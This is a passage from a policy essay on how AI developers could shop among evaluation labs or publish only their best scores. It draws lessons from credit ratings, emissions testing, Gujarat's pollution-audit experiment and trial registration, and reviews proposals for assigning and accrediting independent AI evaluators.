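Shopping can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival model is right 90% of the time, and its developer commissions one test and publishes the result. The 88% model would come out ahead 32% of the time if it also had just one test, but 66% of the time if its developer published the best of five.

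A developer that has done this once may not need to do it again. Suppose lasting differences in method account for three-quarters of the variance between labs, and chance accounts for the rest. If the lab that gave the highest of five scores repeats the test, it will overstate the model's accuracy by about 2.6 points on average. If its methods favour other models equally, the developer can go straight to that lab next time, even without knowing what makes it lenient.

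The gain from shopping depends on how much labs disagree. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five scores would be 1.2 points too high on average, and the 88% model would pass at at least one of five labs 11% of the time instead of 77%. The gain is also smaller if the labs share software, because their errors then tend to be correlated.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) presents a theoretical model of the same mechanism in credit ratings. Every agency gives an unbiased estimate of an investment's quality, but the seller sees several ratings and discloses only the best. Agencies nearly agree about simple investments, so the seller gains little by shopping. They disagree more about complex ones, so the published ratings are too high even though no agency has inflated its estimate. Adding more agencies makes the problem worse. If AI labs behave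 similarly, shopping should help developers more on tests of agents, where honest scores vary widely, than on multiple-choice benchmarks.

A buyer who knew that a score was the best from five labs could correct for the bias by subtracting about 3.5 points, but the developer has no reason to reveal how many labs it tried.

### How repeat business makes testers lenient

These calculations assume that labs stay honest whatever the developer does. Over time, though, a lab may notice that developers who get low scores don't come back.

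Car emissions tests provide some of the best evidence of this. New York State licenses private garages to carry them out at a fixed price, about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* and found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that loses a customer also loses repair work, which is worth far more than the test fee. Servicing and repairing one 2006 Jeep, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year.

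Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, allowing for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so this means about one in 80 of the cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had roughly three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had about five or six rivals.

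The number of rivals near each garage was not random, so cars in areas with more rivals might have been in better condition. Two comparisons make this explanation less likely. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. The effect also appeared in cars from before the 2001 model year, whose tests were easier to cheat, but hardly at all in newer cars. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because researchers changed the auditors' incentives at random.

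New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. They had few regular customers and couldn't attract more by cutting the price, and 40% stopped testing within a year. Many AI evaluation labs are also new and have few customers, although they can compete on price.

Credit rating agencies had much longer histories than AI evaluation labs, yet they rated mortgage-backed securities far too highly before 2008. Banks chose and paid the agencies. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency would go to another.

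Researchers have found evidence both for and against shopping as the main cause. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if some sellers had hidden a less favourable second opinion. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite pattern in collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans or bonds. AAA-rated portions rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. The agencies also adjusted ratings upwards, beyond what their own models supported, when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

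Griffin and colleagues conclude that the agencies were catering to the banks. In a network of AI labs, catering would be harder to deal with than shopping. If a developer hides four low scores out of five, publishing all five reveals them, but publishing doesn't help if all five labs have become lenient to keep the developer's business.

Ordinary corporate bonds show a similar effect. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found that ratings rose when a third agency began to compete with the two largest.

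The evidence from European medical devices is more anecdotal. A manufacturer that needs approval for a higher-risk device can choose among private certifiers in different EU countries, and pays the one it picks. In 2012, undercover reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented metal hip implant, similar to one that its manufacturer had withdrawn. They found certifiers willing to approve it. This shows that manufacturers could find a lenient certifier, but not how many looked for one. The EU has since tightened its rules for certifiers.

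### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

The closest documented case in AI involves many versions of a model on one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and developers advertise high rankings.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and choose which to make public. In a sample of the site's comparisons collected between January and March 2025, they found 27 private versions from Meta, tested before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was possible.

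To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of a small model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap means the higher-scoring model should win only about 52% of votes against the other, and the margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the difference. A developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

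Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their paper reports inconsistent gains, with about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The finding that the best score rises with the number of versions doesn't depend on either figure.

Singh and colleagues couldn't measure how much Meta gained because they never saw the private versions' final scores. Some of Meta's versions were probably better than others, and choosing the best is a normal part of developing a model. The published score is inflated only if it includes votes from the private tests that guided the choice. With entirely new votes, any advantage due to luck would tend to disappear. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and began the study after becoming concerned about how the site treated one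 of their models. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper.

The Chatbot Arena case shows that major AI developers will test many versions before publishing one when an evaluator lets them. It involved only one evaluator, but sending one model to many labs gives developers a similar chance to benefit from luck.

### Whether AI developers shop among labs

Nobody seems to have documented a developer taking the same model to several AI evaluation labs and hiding all but the best result, or dropping a strict lab for a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues expect such shopping when companies choose and pay their evaluators, but their example comes from credit ratings. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a confidential contract could hide both the test and its result. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a developer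 has softened or withheld a negative finding.

Developers' control over outside evaluators is much better documented. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. They also cite reports of developers restricting details about their models and demanding results on very short deadlines.

Timing can limit what an evaluator finds. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. They could not catch problems that arose while the company was training the model or using it internally. A serious finding so close to release could also delay the launch, which puts pressure on an evaluator that hopes to be invited back.

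The assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026 give evaluators more time, but the company still sets many of the limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests, under conditions the two organisations negotiated. NPR reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the company's approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

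Anthropic also selects its evaluators. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still want to keep its access.

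None of this shows that either company chose its evaluators for leniency. OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks, so the company can't publish only the best of four comparable scores. METR's recent report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research caused concern among safety researchers, according to NPR, so a developer's chosen evaluator can still publish uncomfortable findings.

Developers may also have had little reason to shop, because bad results have rarely had serious consequences for them. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of 179 findings of significant risk, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, though companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so. Governments or other policymakers took up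 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, but only one led to binding action. If hospitals or regulators start to require a pass, a low score will do developers much more harm and shopping will become more tempting, so the lack of known cases today is a poor guide to how developers will behave then.

### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have legitimate reasons to choose a lab themselves, and the most important is that labs have different skills. Participants at the CHAI summit said that health AI ranges from reading medical images to automatic billing. A lab that tests billing software well may have nobody who can read an X-ray. A developer that knows its model's weak points may be better than an official at finding a lab able to test them.

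A choice of labs can also make testing cheaper and faster. If the only approved lab has a six-month queue, hospitals must wait for a useful model, and by the time the results arrive the developer may have replaced the version the lab tested. Labs that compete for customers have a reason to automate routine work and keep their prices down. Competition may also encourage better methods, if buyers can recognise them.

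A developer may also have good reasons to commission several tests. It may want to know how its model performs on different populations, or suspect that the first lab made a mistake. A developer that accepted Singapore's first GSM8K score, for example, would have published a figure that was too low. But a developer would be less likely to question a score that was too high, so correcting only the unfavourable mistakes would still produce a bias.

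CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes a study suggesting that competition for customers deters corporate misconduct. Companies that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced competitive pressure. Companies under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries.

The customers in this case want something different from those in the emissions study, which can explain why the findings seem to conflict. People who buy a product usually don't want its maker to neglect safety, so they may punish misconduct by buying elsewhere. A driver whose car pollutes too much wants the garage to break the rules and pass it. Competition among AI evaluation labs should favour accurate tests if hospitals choose the lab, but it may favour high scores if developers do.

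Changing who pays wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Some participants at the CHAI summit worried that developers who paid for a test would expect a stamp of approval, and suggested that hospitals might pay more to avoid this conflict. Others expected developers to pass the cost on to hospitals through higher prices. In that case hospitals would bear the cost while developers kept control of the test.

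### When reputation keeps a lab honest

The strongest argument for letting developers choose their lab is that a lenient lab will eventually lose its reputation. Once buyers stop believing its scores, developers have no reason to pay for them.

The threat of losing other business is weaker for a lab that has little of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab charges $200,000 for a test and a developer may commission ten more. If a lenient report raises the lab's chance of getting that work from 50% to 80%, leniency is worth 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000, before the cost of doing the work. If being caught would cost the lab $10 million in other business, leniency pays only when the chance of being caught is below 6%. For a new lab with only $2 million to lose, leniency pays when the chance is below 30%.

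Specialist labs may be especially vulnerable because their expertise, though a reason to choose them, can make them dependent on the developers they test. Participants at the CHAI summit doubted that a lab could support itself by specialising in one kind of imaging software. If only three developers make that software, losing one could cost the lab a third of its income.

Reputation also works only if somebody notices the error. Suppose a lab reports 92% for a model that is right 88% of the time. A hospital that buys the model and measures 88% will probably attribute the gap to its own patients or labels. If ten hospitals compare results and all find about 88%, they have good reason to suspect the lab. A network that publishes local results can therefore make reputation work better, if the hospitals test the model often enough and the lab's name stays attached to the original score.

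Judging labs by their track records works much less well for rare disasters. If a lab wrongly reports that a model is unlikely to help someone carry out a major cyberattack, years may pass without an attack, and the report will look correct. If an attack does happen, investigators may not be able to tell whether the lab was careless or the attacker was unusually skilled.

A good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled credit rating agencies in *Rating the Raters* and found that concern for reputation kept an agency honest only if enough of its income came from sources other than rating complex products. When those ratings became its main business, an agency with a good enough reputation would start to inflate them, because investors trusted it enough that losing some of that trust would do it little harm. A buyer deciding whether to rely on a lab's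 reputation should ask how much of the lab's income comes from the developer it is testing, as well as how accurate its past reports were.

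## Rules that take the choice of lab away from the developer

The best evidence on how to stop lab shopping comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors, and outsiders rechecked some of the readings, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Under the original rules, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any it caught cheating, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. But each factory chose its own auditor and paid it about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480). A proper audit of a typical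 textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen 233 of them followed new rules and the other 240 followed the old ones. The new system had four parts:

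- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

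Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of those factories were over the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory complied. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points.

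Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories that hadn't chosen them. Better incentives therefore seem to have made the same firms more honest, which is encouraging for a network that has to rely on existing labs.

Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate shrinks by a third or more if a few extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. Honest tests of AI models may change developers' behaviour less, since bad findings have rarely had serious consequences for them.

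The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned. Random assignment isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

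More government inspections were a poor substitute. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a parallel trial in which the regulator roughly doubled its own inspections, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state still hadn't introduced the on-site rechecks four years later. The experiment doesn't show whether audits stay accurate without them.

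### Assigning labs by lot

If a coordinator draws the lab at random, a developer can't pick one for its lenient methods or easy patients. The lab also has less reason to be lenient, because a high score no longer improves its chances of testing the developer's next model. That is true even if only two labs are qualified.

Rotation is weaker if developers can predict which lab is next, because they can time a request to get the lab they want. It is weaker still if they choose the replacement. Gujarat's three-year limit forced factories to change auditors, but they could choose another lenient one.

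A random draw has to be binding. If two of ten labs are lenient, a developer has a 20% chance of drawing one of them, but that chance rises to 49% if it can cancel and redraw twice. The developer should also have to commit to a version of the model before the draw, so that it can't adjust the model to suit the lab.

Assigning labs to developers doesn't prevent a developer from publishing only the best of several results. Testing the 88% model from earlier at three labs instead of one would still more than double its chance of reaching the 90% pass mark, even if a lottery picked all three labs.

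Chance can also distort comparisons between models, because one developer may draw a strict lab and its rival a lenient one. If labs' scores for the same model have a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging the scores of two labs reduces it to 2.1 but doubles the cost of testing. If a model is meant for a particular group of patients, the developer should have to state that use before the draw, and the coordinator should draw only from labs with suitable data.

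### Paying labs from a common fund

When a common fund pays a fixed fee, a developer can't make payment depend on the result, at least not openly. But if developers still choose the lab, lenient labs will get more work. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies had this weakness because it required banks to pay upfront for ratings but still let them choose the agency.

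India's 2025 national rules on environmental audits have the opposite gap. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains that they assign auditors at random and bar those with financial ties to the project. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid, and leave fees to any guidelines the government may issue.

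An AI network could also copy Gujarat's accuracy bonus by hiding transcripts with known answers in a lab's ordinary work and paying more to labs that mark them correctly. The network shouldn't pay labs more for reporting more faults. Kalkar and colleagues would ban both this and pay that depends on a favourable result, since either would give the lab a reason to prefer one answer.

### Registering every test and publishing every result

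The simplest defence against publishing only the best of several results is to record every test publicly before it starts. If a developer registers five tests and publishes one score, buyers can see that four are missing. If it has to publish all five, the extra tests become useful because the average of the five scores has a standard error of only 1.3 points, given the same standard deviation of 3 points.

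In medicine, a complete list of trials has exposed selective publication. Drug companies have to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the trials they plan to use to get a drug approved. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those had been published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's records put the figure at 51%.

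Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients. Many researchers have still registered late or changed their plans after registering. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 published trials in 2009 and found that fewer than half had been properly registered, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. Of the properly registered trials, 31% reported a different main outcome from the registered one. When the researchers could tell what effect a change had, it usually favoured a statistically significant result.

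Publication rules have had similar trouble. A 2007 US law requires those responsible for many clinical trials to post the results on a public website within a year of the trial finishing. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials covered had results posted on time, and 64% had results posted at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not yet imposed any by then.

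An AI evaluation network can make its rules harder to ignore. The coordinator's server could create a record automatically whenever a site downloads a model, so registration wouldn't depend on the developer. Hospitals could refuse to consider a score without a registration number, much as journals refuse unregistered trials.

The record also needs enough detail to show whether anyone changed the test later. Kalkar and colleagues want each evaluator to record a plan before testing. The plan would state the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. Evaluators would have to justify any later changes, and their reports would separate planned tests from exploratory ones. Otherwise a lab could register a plan to measure a system's accuracy on all X-rays and then report only the system's accuracy on the clear ones.

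Abandoned tests should stay on the record too, because a developer might cancel a test when early results look bad. The coordinator could publish how many cases the site had finished, who stopped the test and why. A graphics processor that can't run the model is a good reason to stop, but the site should have to confirm the problem.

Public registration won't cover tests that a developer runs privately outside the network, but these do little harm if the official test uses new cases. Full publication also won't help if every lab has become lenient, or if the test measures the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

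### Limiting retests

A ban on retests would be unfair to a developer whose good model failed because of bad luck or a lab's mistake. But if a second result replaces the first, weak models get another chance to pass by luck. Averaging the two results is a compromise. The table shows the chance of eventually reaching 90% under each rule. It assumes that the developer asks for a retest only after failing, that the coordinator draws a new lab, and that labs' scores again have a standard deviation of 3 points.

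| Rule | Model that is right 88% of the time | Model that is right 92% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No retest | 25% | 75% |
| One retest, which replaces the first result | 44% | 94% |
| One retest, averaged with the first result | 31% | 88% |

Averaging makes sense only if both labs tested the same model. If the developer has fixed a fault, the old score doesn't describe the new version. Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to retest the correction and check that it hasn't caused related problems elsewhere. A developer could abuse this by making a trivial change and asking for a new test, so the network should limit how many attempts each developer gets and keep the scores of earlier versions public. The limit can't be too strict, because leading AI companies release a new model about every two months.

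### When the developer withholds evidence

A developer that can't choose its lab may still be able to choose what the lab sees. If the lab has to report either a pass or a fail, it may hesitate to fail a model when its only reason is that the developer withheld some records. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let the lab report that the evidence was insufficient. They cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency couldn't provide it completely or on time, which hampered later audits.

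This rule works only if buyers treat "insufficient evidence" as seriously as a fail. Otherwise a developer that expects to fail does better by withholding evidence. A lab might also report "insufficient evidence" to avoid a difficult judgement, so its report should list what it asked for and what the developer refused. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an arbitration authority would settle disputes over access, and a developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative.

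### Two proposals for AI

Two US proposals from autumn 2026 combine several of these rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to AI developers. The government would oversee the firms directly. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system, including new auditing firms. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as independent technical experts.

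Under a plan Kalkar and colleagues published in November, a law would require companies to pay in advance into a common fund. A fund administrator would manage the money and hire independent verification organizations (IVOs) to do the evaluations. The administrator would sit within the body that decides which organizations qualify as IVOs but would have its own governance, and neither IVOs nor the companies they test would help run it.

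For each evaluation, qualified IVOs would submit a plan and a price. An allocation committee, whose members would serve fixed terms and declare conflicts of interest, would first check each bidder's methods, expertise, staff and security. It would compare prices only among bidders that met the requirements, and if several did, it would choose by rotation or competition. The company could object to the chosen IVO because of a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The IVO would be paid as it completed agreed stages of the work, whatever it found, and the administrator wouldn't see the findings.

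Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a shorter statement of the result, the conditions under which it applies, and its limitations. This would make it hard to hide a failed evaluation, though outsiders couldn't check the details.

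The main weakness of the federation's plan is that developers can stay out. A developer might join only if it expects a good score, and otherwise keep hiring its own evaluators. Buyers could counter this by accepting only scores from the clearinghouse. A law making fees compulsory would close the gap, but companies would probably fight it harder. Kalkar and colleagues point out that voluntary funds, such as the one Meta set up for its Oversight Board, depend on companies' continued goodwill.

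Kalkar and colleagues' plan leaves more room to influence the choice of evaluator. Bids help match an evaluator's skills to the job, but the committee has to use its judgement, and companies may give technical advice on the request for proposals. A developer could suggest requirements that only a friendly evaluator meets. It might be safer for the committee to decide only which bidders are qualified and then draw one at random.

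*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published earlier in Tech Policy Press, proposes that an independent non-profit run the fund. This could also ease the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool their money.

### Objections to assigned labs

The most immediate problem is a shortage of skilled labs. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the state's new law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. Drawing at random from unqualified labs would make the tests fairer, but they would still be bad tests. Kalkar and colleagues would approve each IVO for particular kinds of work and let specialists form consortia. For some tests there may be only one suitable lab, and then the network has to rely on publication and rechecks. Labs also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues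 suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know a client is expensive.

The body that assigns the labs may also come under the influence of developers or politicians. Gujarat reduced this risk by having software make the random draw, so that officials can't steer it. Publishing every draw would help outsiders spot manipulation. If ten labs with equal chances share 20 tests of one developer's models, the chance that any lab gets eight or more is only about 0.4%. But an official could still keep strict labs off the eligible list, so the network should also publish its reasons for admitting or rejecting each lab. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that India's national rules are unclear about who has authority and not transparent enough, which could undermine auditors' credibility.

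Developers may also worry that labs will leak their secrets. Suppose each lab that receives a model has a 2% chance of leaking it. If a developer always uses the same lab, the risk stays at 2%, but with five different labs it rises to nearly 10%. The coordinator can reduce the risk by including only labs that pass security checks and, where possible, running tests in enclaves. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest confidentiality agreements, limits on copying, and loss of IVO status for evaluators that mishandle secrets. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established how much protection is enough.

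Finally, a fixed fee is hardest on small developers. A $200,000 test would cost a company with $5 million in revenue 4% of its income, but a company with $955 million only 0.02%. Kalkar and colleagues propose a sliding scale. If nine companies of the smaller size and one of the larger needed one test each, the total cost would be $2 million. They could cover it by each paying 0.2% of revenue, which is $10,000 for each small company and $1.91 million for the large one. The large company would provide more than 95% of the money, and if the scheme were voluntary, it could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a result.

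Better testing can be worth the extra cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI tests.

### The failed plan to assign credit raters

The United States came close to adopting assigned raters after the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to create a board that would choose which agency gave a complex investment its first rating. Investors would have held most of the seats. The board could have used a lottery or rotation, or taken agencies' past accuracy into account, but it couldn't have considered which agency the seller preferred. Sellers could still have bought further ratings from agencies of their choice, but investors could have compared them with the assigned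 one.

After negotiations with the House of Representatives, the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, left out the plan and required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first. Critics argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve their ratings, that the board would struggle to judge their quality, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. In its December 2012 report, the SEC's staff recommended a public discussion, which took place the following May. The SEC did not go on to set up an assignment system.

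Some of these criticisms would also apply to AI evaluation labs. Guaranteed work could make a lab complacent, which is why Gujarat's rechecks and accuracy bonus matter. But nobody tried assigned ratings, so the plan's failure doesn't show that they would have been inaccurate.

Gujarat's reform had unusual advantages. 3ie reports that factories, auditors and the regulator agreed that the old system wasn't working, and the regulator had helped design the experiment. Even so, the reform took three years to get court approval. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on similar schemes, but by 2019 neither had changed its rules.

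## Who approves and oversees the labs

Choosing a lab at random protects buyers only if every lab in the pool is competent. Somebody has to decide which labs may take part, check their work afterwards and remove those that do poor work. In most industries that rely on outside testing, accreditation bodies do this.

### What an accreditation body checks

Accreditation is a formal finding that a lab is competent to carry out particular kinds of tests. Many countries have a single national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, while in the United States several compete. Assessors from these bodies read a lab's records, interview its staff and watch them work. They return regularly, and the body can suspend the accreditation of a lab that no longer meets the standard.

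For testing labs, that standard is usually ISO/IEC 17025. A lab that wanted accreditation to test pneumonia models would have to show that its staff are trained, that its method suits the purpose and that its records would let someone else repeat a test. It would also have to estimate the uncertainty of its results and check them against other labs' results, for example through proficiency tests. The uncertainty estimate should cover every important source of error, so a lab that counted only chance variation from sampling patients and ignored errors in its marking software should fail.

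ISO/IEC 17025 covers labs of every kind, so it doesn't specify how many X-rays a lab needs or how to grade a chatbot. Much depends on whether the assessors know enough about AI to recognise a bad test. The standard requires labs to identify and reduce risks to their impartiality, but accredited labs can still take money from the developer, and even a developer's own in-house lab can become accredited.

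A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, covers organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. An auditor might check who must approve a new model and how the company handles complaints. A developer could pass such an audit and still sell an inaccurate model, so a hospital that wants to rely on an accuracy figure should ask whether the lab that measured it is accredited for that kind of test.

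Overseers also have to keep checking labs after first approving them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing independent verification organizations (IVOs) should review some of their finished evaluations, as the US audit regulator does with company audits. It would review a random sample, plus the evaluations with the highest stakes and those that drew credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the IVO would have to redo the work at its own expense. An IVO with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments.

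They also say that the oversight body shouldn't run evaluations itself, because that would be a conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticises a US executive order from June 2026, which lets the director of the National Security Agency both set a classified standard for AI models' hacking abilities and decide which models meet it. The federation would bring in government-funded research centres as outside assessors, because these centres don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

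### Why recognition is only as strong as the weakest approver

Accreditation bodies also assess one another periodically, using teams drawn from several bodies, under an international arrangement set up by their association, ILAC. Those that pass agree to treat each other's accredited labs as equivalent to their own. Buyers in Germany can then accept a test result from a lab in Korea without paying for a second test. Regulators can still refuse the result, because the arrangement doesn't bind them.

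Mutual recognition could save hospitals a lot of duplicated work, but it also lets bad labs look for a lenient approver. Suppose ten accreditation bodies recognise each other. Nine of them would wrongly approve 5% of incompetent labs, and the tenth would approve 50%. An incompetent lab that applied to one at random would have a 9.5% chance of approval. If it knew which body was lenient, its chance would be 50%, and if it could apply to all ten in turn, it would be

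1 − (0.95⁹ × 0.5) ≈ 68%

The lab's results would then count everywhere, including in the nine places that would probably have rejected the lab. This is like lab shopping, except that here the labs choose a lenient accreditation body. Accreditation bodies have a similar motive for leniency, since the labs they assess usually pay their fees.

The EU limits this by allowing each country only one national accreditation body and normally requiring labs to use their own country's. An AI evaluation network could also make accreditation bodies tell each other about rejected applications, and it could compare how well each body's labs do in proficiency tests. If 30% of the labs approved by one body failed, against 5% elsewhere, the network would have good reason to stop recognising that body's approvals.

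### The health AI network that never opened

The most ambitious attempt to build an approved network of AI labs came from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). Its leaders proposed the idea in a medical journal in late 2023. In March 2024 its chief executive, Brian Anderson, said he expected about 30 labs to open that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. The labs would publish public report cards. Anderson compared the plan to *Consumer Reports*, a US magazine that tests household products.

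According to CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI*, the group would have certified labs to ISO/IEC 17025, starting with organisations that already tested AI, and required test data that met US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance. CHAI expected the standard to help keep labs free of commercial conflicts, which is probably too much to expect.

By August 2024 about 32 member organisations had shown interest, and CHAI promised to announce two labs by the end of the year. When about 80 people from its member organisations met that October, they still didn't agree on who the labs' main customers would be. Fierce Healthcare reports that many expected developers to pay for a test before seeking FDA approval. But plenty of health software never needs that approval, and a large hospital that builds a model for its own patients may see no reason to pay an outside lab. One doctor suggested that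 a hospital thinking of buying a product split the cost of testing with the developer, whose share would grow over time.

Conflicts of interest were just as hard to settle. Many of the likely labs were health systems, universities or AI companies, and some also build models. Developers worried about handing their intellectual property to a lab inside a competing institution. Republican members of Congress feared that large CHAI members such as Google and Microsoft would judge smaller rivals, which CHAI denied. A participant at the meeting pointed out that some manufacturing labs test their own products but have to make very detailed disclosures. Similar disclosures by AI evaluation labs would warn buyers about a conflict but not remove it.

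Anderson later said that the plan collapsed around the start of President Trump's second term, in early 2025. CHAI announced no change until June, when it began promoting companies that help hospitals manage the AI they already use. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, it is unclear whether the 32 interested organisations ever learned that the plan had changed.

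In an October 2025 newspaper article, two senior US health officials, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and said its ties to the Biden administration made it incapable of impartial guidance. Two Biden officials had been non-voting members of its board until July 2024. O'Neill and Makary also refused to make taxpayers fund assurance labs that the government couldn't hold accountable. Amazon and Microsoft then left CHAI.

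### Competing explanations for the failure

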